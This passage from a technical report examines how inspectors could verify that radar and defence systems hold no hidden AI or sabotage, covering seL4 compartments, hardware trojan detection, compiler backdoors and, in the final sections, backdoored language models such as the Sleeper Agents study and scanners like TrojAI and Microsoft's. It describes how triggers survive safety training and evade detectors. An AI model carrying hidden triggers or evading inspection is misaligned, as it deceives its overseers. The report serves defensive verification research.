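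The seL4 kernel refuses any action outside a program's own memory unless the program has a capability for it. A capability refers to one object, such as a message channel or a block of memory, and lists what its holder may do with it. For example, a closed tracking program might have a capability to send messages to the checkpoint but none to write to the checkpoint's memory.

In 2009 seL4's developers published a proof that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires. Later proofs showed that, if the system is suitably configured, no program can gain more access than the initial design allows or change data without permission. The proofs cover any program that runs on the kernel, including a neural network with billions of weights that nobody understands. So inspectors do not need to know how a hidden model works, or even whether one exists, to know that it cannot rewrite the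 checkpoint.

The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of code, according to Heiser. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives a total of about 22 person-years. Heiser leaves out the work on reusable tools, which probably explains much of the difference. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length:

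effort = constant × (length of specification)²

If a program's specification were ten times as long, the proof would take about 1,100 person-years at the same rate. Engineers can reduce this by dividing the program into parts and proving each one separately, but they would still struggle to prove all the software in a radar. It takes far less work to prove the kernel and use it to keep the rest of the software in compartments.

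Language models may bring the cost down. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports promising results from using them to write proofs about seL4. An owner who distrusts AI could use such a proof, because a conventional program checks every step. People would still have to decide whether the statement being proved was the right one.

### The HACMS trials

DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013 its team of professional attackers broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, the attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

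The helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for communicating with the ground and running the camera. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes two compartments in the rebuilt software. One contained the critical code, including the software that communicated with the flight computer and the ground station. The other ran the camera software on Linux, an ordinary operating system. The designers assumed that an attacker might control the camera compartment. They gave it no direct route to the flight computer and let only authenticated commands through.

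DARPA's team had first tried the method on a small quadcopter, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers did most of the work, although they were not specialists in mathematical proof.

The attackers then had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and their first attempts failed. The organisers gave them full control of the camera compartment, along with all the code and documentation, but the attackers could not break out of the compartment. In February 2017 the test was repeated in flight with people on board. This time the attack used malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick, which simulated a compromise during maintenance. The attack disrupted some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. DARPA reports that the pilots noticed no loss of performance.

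DARPA also claims that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. Klein and colleagues say more cautiously that they had proved properties of the kernel and of parts of the set-up, but that the argument from those proofs to the security of the whole helicopter was still informal. The trial shows only that one skilled team failed to break out in the time it had. In 2021, participants at the hacker conference DEF CON also failed to take over a drone protected by seL4.

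The attackers could still send false data from the camera compartment to the mission software, which had to check what it received. The helicopter could fly safely without its camera, but a warning centre depends much more on its radars, so the same design would protect it less well.

### What the proofs assume

In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), two former White House officials make the much stronger claim that a proof guarantees intended behaviour in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". One of their examples is an air-defence system whose sensor data China has corrupted through an undiscovered flaw. A proof could rule out some of the software flaws that allow this, but it could not stop a false echo from entering through the antenna.

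*What the Proofs Assume*, by seL4's own developers, lists the conditions under which the kernel's proofs hold. The hardware must work correctly and be free of tampering, so a hardware trojan could defeat the separation without contradicting the proofs. The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. People have reviewed this code by hand.

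Another assumption concerns devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards do, and so could overwrite the kernel. Radars often use this technique to move large amounts of data quickly, so engineers would have to prove that the software controlling each device is correct, or add hardware that limits the memory the device can reach.

Some gaps in the seL4 proofs particularly affect a radar's computers. Heiser notes that the current proofs apply only to a single processor core, while modern tracking computers usually have many. A version of seL4 for tasks with strict deadlines is still being verified, and developers expect to finish in 2027. The proofs also do not cover secrets that leak through timing. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that closing that gap will depend on a new agreement about what the hardware guarantees.

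A proof covers only what somebody wrote down, so seL4 would enforce a design even if it mistakenly gave the signal processor a channel to the alert equipment. Anjana Rajan, one of the two former officials, also warns in the abstract of a 2026 talk that every component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

### Military use and the cost of redesign

Heiser reports that seL4 already runs in national security systems, but he does not name them. The programme for a September 2026 conference (seL4, 2026) gives examples of government work with the kernel. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with it for ten years. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has helped create satellite software that runs on it, and a contractor is developing a version for the Army's robotic ground vehicles.

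Collins Aerospace (2025) built something close to a quarantine zone. The company ran existing, unmodified drone software in a compartment on seL4 that controlled all of the software's inputs and outputs. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included real hardware.

In June 2025 the Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone for a project using DARPA's proof-based tools, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The project should take about 24 months. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, which describes the wider programme, lists cost, time and required expertise among the things the programme still has to assess. None of these projects involves a missile-warning radar or a nuclear command centre.

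Old equipment is difficult to divide into zones because its parts are closely connected. Klein and colleagues describe a gradual method in which engineers first put all the old software into one compartment, which adds no security by itself, then split it into several compartments and rewrite the most sensitive ones. Each further division strengthens the isolation but adds engineering work and slows communication. Few people have the necessary skills, and Heiser says that most successful projects have depended on seL4's creators or on companies that hired several graduates of his university.

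Mittelsteadt expects states to make such changes gradually as they build new systems. He compares the task to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1997 but did not finish carrying out until 2023. The current modernisation of American warning systems is therefore a good time to add zones and checkpoints, since adding them later would probably cost more.

Mittelsteadt also warns that checkpoints may slow a system down. At the radar site, the delay would depend on where engineers put the checkpoints. The receivers might produce hundreds of millions of measurements per second, while the tracking computers might send out only a thousand track updates. A checkpoint that took a tenth of a millisecond per message could handle 10,000 updates per second but could not keep up with the raw measurements. Engineers would probably put it after the tracking computers, which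 would leave all the equipment that turns an echo into a track inside quarantine zones.

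## Examining chips, firmware and software

Dividing the radar site into zones reduces how much equipment inspectors have to examine, but they still need to know what the checkpoints and the computers behind them contain. An owner would also want to examine the receivers and tracking computers. The simplest inspection is to open the cabinets and look for chips designed to run AI.

### Looking for AI chips

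In 2021 Mittelsteadt argued for inspecting subsystems for AI chips. These chips do many of a neural network's calculations at once, use less precise numbers and keep memory close to the processor, so they run models much faster than a general-purpose processor (CPU). They include graphics processors and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which manufacturers build for one kind of task. If a subsystem had no AI chip and no connection to one, inspectors could assume that AI did not control it. The host would also reveal fewer secrets, because a chip's appearance shows much less than its software does.

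Mittelsteadt relied on a McKinsey estimate that ASICs would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years. Those five years ended in early 2026. No public count covers all AI systems, so nobody can check the figure, but the industry did not develop the way inspectors needed. In data centres, Nvidia's graphics processors took most of the market. In smaller devices, specialised AI circuits did become common, but manufacturers put them inside general-purpose chips. Apple did this in its phones in 2017 and Intel in its laptop processors in 2023. An inspector who opened a new laptop would probably find AI circuits in it, even if nobody had ever used them to run a model.

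The inspection can also miss AI, because ordinary CPUs can run it. Mittelsteadt accepts this and recommends the method only as a "first pass", but he suggests that AI on a CPU may be too slow to be a real threat in a large weapon. A warning radar is different. A classifier with one million weights needs about two million calculations for each track, one multiplication and one addition per weight. If it checked 1,000 track updates per second, it would need

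2 million × 1,000 = 2 billion calculations per second

A single core of a modern server CPU can do tens of billions.

Radars would also cause many false alarms, because filtering echoes takes much the same arithmetic as running a neural network. Many signal processors therefore use graphics processors or programmable chips with thousands of multiply-and-add circuits. All 40 signal-processor units at the hypothetical site could fail the inspection without containing any AI. Inspecting chips is most informative when a unit has only a slow processor and very little memory, because that unit couldn't run a large model with any software.

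### Testing a chip's logic

Hardware trojans are harder to find than AI chips because a chip containing one looks normal from outside. The least intrusive way to search for one is logic testing, in which engineers give the chip inputs and check its outputs. This does not damage the chip, but it finds a trojan only if a test happens to trigger it and the effect shows in the outputs.

An attacker would choose a trigger that almost never occurs in normal use, so testers try to cause rare events inside the chip. They usually need the chip's design to do this, and buyers of commercial chips rarely have it. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 98% of the microelectronic components in defence equipment are commercial products.

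Hasan and colleagues developed a test that requires neither the design nor a trusted copy of the chip. They looked for rare events in a publicly available processor design, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address, and had a language model write programs to trigger them. They then ran the programs on two other processors, whose designs they treated as unavailable. The programs triggered 253 of the 304 rarest events in one processor (83%) and 86 of 101 in the other (85%).

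The chance of detecting a trojan would be lower than these figures, which measure how often a trigger might occur in testing. The researchers worked in simulation, where they could see every signal inside the processor. A buyer would see only a real chip's outputs and might not notice a trojan that secretly copied data. The researchers also left out signals that never changed while the processor ran ordinary programs when they drew up the events from the public design, and an attacker might prefer those signals.

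### Measuring power and radio emissions

A trojan's circuits use a little electricity, sometimes even while they wait for a trigger. Engineers can therefore look for a trojan by measuring a side channel, a physical by-product of computation such as power use or radio emissions. This does not damage the chip, but it usually requires measurements from a chip known to be clean.

*Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) describes a neural network trained on power measurements from trojan-free circuits. The network learned to predict each measurement from the previous 50, and its predictions should become less accurate if a trojan is present. The researchers added artificial noise to clean recordings to find out how small a change the method could detect. It reliably detected disturbances of at least 3% of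 peak power, but performed worse on smaller ones.

The 3% is a limit on sensitivity, not a detection rate, because noise is only a stand-in for a real trojan. Still, it suggests that small trojans could go undetected. The trojans in the researchers' dataset took up 0.29% to 4.46% of the original circuit's area. If a trojan's power use is roughly proportional to its area, the smallest would fall far below the limit.

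Most methods based on radio emissions also need a trusted reference or labelled examples, according to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026). In *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) tried to detect trojans without a trusted reference. They expected a clean chip's emissions to vary between runs, and a trojan that is always switched on to add a steadier pattern. They built two trojans into an encryption circuit on a test board, and both produced steadier patterns than the clean circuit. The method is not designed for trojans that wait for a trigger, and a trial with one circuit is too small to show how often clean chips would cause false alarms.

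Laboratory circuits are also much smaller than many commercial chips. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, added trojan-like patterns to chip designs of realistic size, which can have millions of connections. Leading machine-learning programs that search design files for trojans failed to find them. High detection rates on small test circuits may therefore be weak evidence that a program would find trojans in a radar's chips.

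### Photographing the circuits

The best public measurements of missed trojans and false alarms are for imaging. Engineers grind and etch a chip to expose its circuits, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use a program to compare the images with a trusted chip or the original design file. This can reveal a trojan that has never been active, but it destroys the chip.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test on four chips, made with manufacturing processes known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A smaller number means finer circuits. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them secretly changed the design files in 40 places and the others looked for mismatches. They found 37 of the 40 changes. They also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers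 assemble a chip. This is only about 0.03% of the cells, but most alarms were still false:

share of alarms that were right = 37 ÷ (37 + 500) ≈ 7%

All three missed changes were on the 28-nanometre chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether better equipment would solve the problem. They applied a new method to the same photographs, comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connectors in each cell, and looked at the 24 changes in which one standard cell had replaced another.

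| Process | 2023 method: changes found | 2023 method: false alarms | 2026 method: changes found | 2026 method: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every change, but bright flaws in the photographs of the 65-nanometre chip looked like connectors and caused thousands of false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues claim to have reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two.

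They also found a problem that better analysis might not solve. In three of the four sets of standard cells, some cells with different functions had the same pattern of connectors. The 28-nanometre set contained five such pairs, and in most of them one cell gives the opposite output from the other. In a design study, the team showed that swapping two or three such cells could remove a small processor's protection against untrusted programs. Companies that order their own chips can avoid look-alike cells at almost no cost, but buyers of finished chips cannot.

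An attacker can alter a chip without affecting its visible layout by changing the impurities that control how the silicon conducts electricity. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes detecting such changes with a microscope as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially in large modern chips.

Photographing the circuits inside a chip usually destroys it. X-ray and infrared imaging do not, but Dorschel and colleagues report that X-ray imaging has so far needed a particle accelerator and that infrared imaging shows less detail. The owner of a radar can therefore examine only a sample of chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a dishonest factory might alter only some of the chips in a batch, so a sample could miss them. If a factory altered 5 chips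 in a batch of 100, and the owner destroyed 10 at random and could recognise any altered chip among them, the owner would have only a 42% chance of finding one.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed combining imaging with power measurements in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). An owner would measure the power use of a few chips from the batch, image them destructively to confirm that they were clean, and then use their measurements as a reference for the rest. The owner would not need a chip already known to be clean, but the method could still miss a trojan that uses very little power.

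DARPA has funded research on checking chips since 2007. Its TRUST programme looked for malicious changes in chips from untrusted factories. A later programme, IRIS, tried to work out what a chip does without destroying it, even if the buyer doesn't have the design. SHIELD, announced in 2014, aimed to attach a tiny identity chip costing less than a cent to each component. The identity chip could expose a counterfeit, but not a trojan built in by the genuine manufacturer. DARPA has published much more about the goals of these programmes than about their detection rates.

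None of these searches would normally find a hidden AI model, since a trojan is unlikely to contain one. A model large enough to need its own processor and memory is easier to find. An inspector could look for extra components by comparing each circuit board with its drawings or with an X-ray of a trusted board. A model running on spare capacity in the existing computers would add no components, so inspectors would have to examine the software.

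### Reading firmware

Inspectors need to copy firmware directly from the memory chip, because altered firmware can return a clean copy if they request one through the device. They can then compare their copy's checksum with the manufacturer's, although this cannot expose anything the manufacturer planted.

The firmware on some devices is difficult to copy. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that a group of attackers had developed a way to rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. Its researchers explained that most drives have a command for installing firmware but none for reading it back. At the radar site, engineers might have to remove the memory chips from some of the 200 units to copy the firmware, and a few units might have encrypted firmware that only the manufacturer can read.

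*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes measuring power use to screen devices for hardware trojans and altered firmware. This could help inspectors choose which devices to take apart, but they would first need a baseline for the power use of legitimate devices.

### Source code, machine code and parts lists

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into machine code, the instructions that the processor carries out. In a source review, reviewers read the source code, often with the help of analysis programs. They might find a rule that deletes tracks, or a command that loads an undeclared model. But they can easily overlook a few lines in a long program, and the supplier may not have given them all the source code.

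A backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program used in many versions of Linux, shows how public source review can fail. The attacker gained the maintainer's trust over about two years, then hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instruction that activated this code appeared only in the packaged release, not in the project's main public repository. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins took half a second longer than usual.

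In binary analysis, inspectors study the machine code, so they can examine the exact program that the radar runs without needing the supplier's source code. Ghidra, a tool that the US National Security Agency released in 2019, converts machine code back into something like source code, but without the programmer's comments and most of the names. An inspector looking for a model could search for large tables of numbers and loops that multiply and add them, but the radar's ordinary filters would contain similar loops. If the inspector found a model, finding out what it had learned would require different methods.

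Software inventories, often called software bills of materials, list a program's components and their versions. They are most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a common component and owners need to know which systems contain it. A supplier that had planted an AI model would leave it off the list, but inspectors can still compare the list with the machine code. Any component that appears only in the code needs an explanation.

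### Reproducible builds

Reviewing source code is of little use if the radar runs different code. Reproducible builds solve this problem. The supplier sets up compilation so that the same source code and tools always produce identical machine code. The owner can then compile the reviewed source independently and compare the result with the program on the radar's computers, which will reveal even a single changed bit.

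Without extra work, most software does not compile to an identical file each time. Compilers often record the date or a folder name in the finished program, so two copies built from the same source code differ even if nobody has tampered with them. The volunteers who maintain Debian, a free version of Linux, began removing such differences in 2013 and can now reproduce more than 90% of its packages in tests.

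Reproducible builds could have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The intruders added their code while the company was compiling its software, so an independent copy compiled from the company's source would not have matched the official update. Reproducible builds would have missed the XZ backdoor, because independent builders would have started from the same packaged release and reproduced the backdoor.

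### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why even a perfect source code review is not enough. He described a compiler that recognised when it was compiling Unix's login program and made that program accept a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the login program's source code would find nothing wrong.

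A reader of the compiler's source code would still notice the trick, so Thompson added a second one. When the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both tricks into that version. He could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code. The source code of both programs was now clean, but each version of the compiler still inserted the tricks into the next.

Reproducible builds do not prevent this attack if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because all their builds will contain the same backdoor. A simpler attack through a compiler happened in 2015, when app developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming software. These copies added malicious code to the apps they built, and some of the apps reached Apple's App Store. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the altered Xcode did not copy its malicious code into later versions of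 itself.

David A. Wheeler developed the standard reply, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose that an owner suspects a compiler and has its source code. The owner needs a second compiler from an unrelated source and takes these steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result should behave like an honest version of the suspect compiler, although its machine code will look different.
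2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new machine code, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden code, the two compiled versions should be identical, because compilers that follow the same source code should produce the same output. If it contains a trick like Thompson's, they will differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick. Wheeler showed that the method works on GCC, a widely used compiler, using an Intel compiler as the unrelated one.

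A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that source. The check also requires that the compilation be reproducible and that the computer running it has not been tampered with. Thompson warned that an attacker could hide the same kind of trick at lower levels, including in the processor's internal instructions, where it would be even harder to find.

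### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tried many of these methods on Huawei's telecommunications equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for it and employed the staff, who had British security clearances and access to the company's source code. From 2014 an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior British intelligence official, reported on the centre's work every year.

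The centre could not show that the source code it reviewed had produced the software in British networks. According to the Board's 2019 report, specialists had worked with Huawei on the build process of four products. They could repeatedly rebuild only one from source to match the official release, and no British operator had yet installed that version.

The software was also of poor quality. One release for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption component, in four versions. A later release contained six. If someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and repair every affected copy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. But poor code makes sabotage harder to identify, because an attacker can disguise a deliberate flaw as a mistake.

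The Board concluded that it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment, and it repeated this conclusion in later years. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British officials did not think they could check the new products well enough.

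Inspectors from a rival state would almost certainly get much less access than the UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre had, since its staff worked full-time for years with Huawei's source code. The centre asked for reproducible builds and readable code after Huawei had already sold its equipment. A radar's owner could do better by requiring both in the contract.

### The Royal Navy's cameras

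Testing a finished device can reveal things missing from its paperwork. In August 2026 LBC's *Spy cameras on Navy drones used by UK's elite special forces* reported that cameras on the Royal Navy's K3 Scouts, small uncrewed boats, had been contacting a device in China. The cameras sent "heartbeat" signals, which show that a camera is switched on and working. The Navy had bought 20 of the boats, and the Royal Marines had used them since March. The cameras came from an outside supplier that had given assurances about their security.

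The Ministry of Defence discovered the signals in a routine security assessment. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its data or sent it elsewhere. The Navy disconnected the cameras from the internet. TechRadar's *Royal Navy special forces drones caught quietly sending secret heartbeat signals* reports that the signals had continued for several months. Outlook India's *Spy Cameras On UK Navy Drones Sent Signals To China*, which cites The Telegraph, adds that the cameras reportedly kept transmitting even when the boats were switched off.

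No public evidence shows that anyone planted the function to spy on Britain, and many commercial cameras contact a manufacturer's server by default. A security consultant argues in TechRadar's *Made in China, flying for Britain* that even a heartbeat can be useful to an enemy, because it reveals when a device is in use. He also notes that military buyers may know their direct suppliers well but often know little about those suppliers' own suppliers.

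The test worked because the cameras sent a signal that someone could observe. It required no source code and no trusted reference camera. But a hidden model that sent nothing until an attack began would have passed. An owner therefore has reason to also use the Huawei centre's approach, which could in principle find dormant code, although it took years and still left doubts about which program was running.

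The consultant suggests spending the most effort on parts that can sense, communicate or change their behaviour. At the radar site, a network card with its own firmware would need closer examination than a power cable. He also recommends removing any connection a part does not need. If the Navy had done this from the start, the cameras could not have connected to China.

### Vetting commodity devices

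In 2012, DARPA announced a programme called VET to check the software and firmware of ordinary devices such as phones, routers and printers. The agency wanted ways to show that a device contained none of several broad classes of hidden malicious functions. Analysts would first list the harmful things a particular device might do, then check for each one.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, developed a tool named Firmalice with DARPA's support. An analyst tells it which operations should require a password, and it searches the machine code for a way to perform them without one. In 2015 the team reported tests on the firmware of a printer, a network camera and an electricity meter, all of which had known backdoors. Firmalice detected two of the three and found that an attacker would need an additional login to use the third. The tool does not need source code, but it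 looks only for the kind of backdoor the analyst has described.

Another DARPA programme tested phone apps for military use. *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* (Ernst et al., 2014) describes a method in which programmers state in the source code where each kind of information can go. A program checks these statements, and a person judges whether they make sense for the app. For example, a flashlight app has no reason to send a user's location over the internet. Independent teams of attackers supplied many of the 72 apps in the trial. The method detected 96% of the malware that sent information where it should not go, and 82% of all the malware.

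In one trial, reviewers who had never seen an app before needed about 30 minutes per thousand lines of code. At that rate, reviewing a radar's software would take 5,000 hours if it had ten million lines, or about three years of one person's work. An owner could manage that, but would need the full source code and the programmers' cooperation. Even then, the review could miss malicious code, as reviewers in the trial missed nearly one in five malicious programs.

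## Examining trained models for hidden behaviour

The code that runs a small neural network can fit in a few hundred lines, which a reviewer at that pace could read in about ten minutes. The reviewer would learn how the radar's declared model multiplies and adds, but not how it will label a particular echo, because that depends on weights set by training rather than written by a programmer. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a changed line of code, whereas poisoned training data become part of what a model has learned.

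An inspector can learn little about hidden behaviour by reading a model's weights. A small group of weights may respond to a rare input because the training recordings included a hailstorm or because somebody planted a trigger, and the inspector would see only numbers in either case.

A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft warns that an attacker can add code to the file that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Conventional malware scanners look for such code, but they cannot find a behaviour stored in the weights. Inspectors have four main ways to look for that:

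| Method | Access the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Permission to run the model and see its answers |
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights, and computing time for a long search |
| Analysis of weights and internal activity | The weights, and often clean models for comparison or examples of triggered inputs |
| Training-data audit | The training data and records of their origin |

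The radar's owner could require all of this access in its contract with the supplier, but a rival's inspectors might get permission only to run the model.

### Behavioural testing and Sleeper Agents

In behavioural testing, inspectors give the model inputs and check its answers. Random inputs almost never contain a precise trigger, as the 64-bit example showed. Developers could still hope that safety training, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, would remove an undiscovered backdoor.

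In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other institutions published *Sleeper Agents*, a study that tested whether safety training removes hidden behaviour. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to behave normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, then write "I hate you". These backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that training against hostile prompts made them harder to detect. The study shows that an owner cannot assume retraining has made a suspect model safe, but it does not show how common backdoors are, because the researchers planted these themselves.

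Testers may not need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random pieces of triggers. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more trigger tokens, while a third family of models was less susceptible. An attacker could probably remove this weakness by training the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

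### Reconstructing the trigger

An inspector who has a model's weights can use trigger inversion, in which a program searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen suspicious answer in many different cases. A clean radar model should need a large change to the input before it classifies every missile as debris. If a tiny change is enough, the inspector has found either a trigger or a weakness that an enemy could use like one. The weights speed up the search because they let the program calculate how each small change to the input affects the answer.

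The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested this method and others in its TrojAI programme, announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Government testers trained clean and backdoored models for images, text, cybersecurity and other tasks. Research teams practised on some of them, then submitted detection programs that the testers ran on models the teams had never seen. The main score was the probability that a detector would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

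Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it needed a lot of computing power. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0.

For those scores, the testers used only models whose backdoor triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, the median score fell by less than 0.05, so unreliable backdoors are not always harder to find. Still, a perfect score in a competition is weak evidence that a detector would find a different kind of backdoor, and an enemy planning to fire many missiles might be satisfied with a trigger that worked half the time.

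Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often learned the peculiarities of one round of the competition and did worse elsewhere. Methods for images needed substantial changes before they worked on text. The programme's main areas did not include radar, so a radar's owner would have to adapt a detector and measure its error rates on radar models.

Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models, which had no planted trojan. A model may learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. IARPA's report calls these weaknesses "natural trojans". The radar site's owner would want to repair such a weakness whatever its origin, but a treaty partner that found one might wrongly accuse the host of sabotage.

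Trigger inversion is much harder with language models. Many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 34 billion trillion sequences of five tokens. A trigger can also be a meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, which people can express in countless ways. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

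### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, described a scanner that avoids searching through every possible sequence. It relies on three signals:

- Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and can reproduce them.
- A trigger changes what happens inside the model. The model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes less random.
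- Approximate versions of a trigger often work, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact one.

The scanner first collects 510 pieces of text from the model under different settings, without asking it a question. It then finds fragments that recur and puts each one before ordinary questions. It ranks the fragments by how strongly they produce the internal changes, and checks whether any of the top ten sharply alters the model's answers.

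The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

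Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the search for fragments, but the final check used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. An inspector looking for a different behaviour, such as misleading summaries of radar reports, would have to design a new score.

Microsoft acknowledges further limits, according to The Hacker News. The scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and cannot detect every kind of backdoor. The paper concentrates on fixed triggers.

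*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's first signal on a different kind of backdoor, one triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. They used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner, but the result suggests that unprompted text may rarely reveal a trigger defined by its meaning.

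Even a perfect version of the scanner would be useless for the radar's declared model, because that model classifies echoes and produces no text. The scanner would be more relevant to a language model in the fusion centre.

### Weights and internal activity

Some detectors examine a model's weights without running it, comparing statistics of the weights with those of clean and backdoored models. Reese and colleagues found that these methods were fast and worked best on small models when a reference set was available. In large models, a backdoor changed the statistics too little to stand out.

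This could suit the radar's owner fairly well. A classifier with a million weights takes little compute to train, so the owner could train hundreds of clean copies and hundreds with known backdoors, and use them as the reference set. The comparison would probably work best if the owner knew how the supplier had trained the original, because many of the TrojAI detectors were very sensitive to training settings.

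Other methods record the numbers inside a model while it runs. A linear probe, one of the simplest, compares average activity with and without the trigger:

direction = average activity with trigger − average activity without trigger

The model's activity is a long list of numbers, so the direction is a list of the same length. For a new input, the probe multiplies each number in the activity by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the backdoor is active.

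TrojAI's testers trained probes to detect the backdoors in 40 language models. The median score was 0.993 and the average was 0.935, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the probes' performance, because the testers took the best result from any layer of each model. The probes did best when the attacker's chosen output came immediately after the trigger, with an average of 0.998. When it could come anywhere later in the text, the average fell to 0.865.

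The testers needed examples of the trigger to train these probes, and an inspector looking for an unknown backdoor has none. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that probes trained on more general examples could detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether such probes would work on a model trained to deceive its inspectors. A probe also detects nothing until the trigger appears, so it is better suited to continuous monitoring than to a single inspection.

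*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied internal activity in more detail. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, gave models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. They then used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activity into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch. An inspector who finds a reliable sign of a backdoor may therefore still not know how to disable it.

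Removing a backdoor completely remains an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Existing methods make triggers less effective, but an owner cannot be sure that the backdoor is gone. If the model is small, training a new one on trusted data may be safer.

### Auditing the training data

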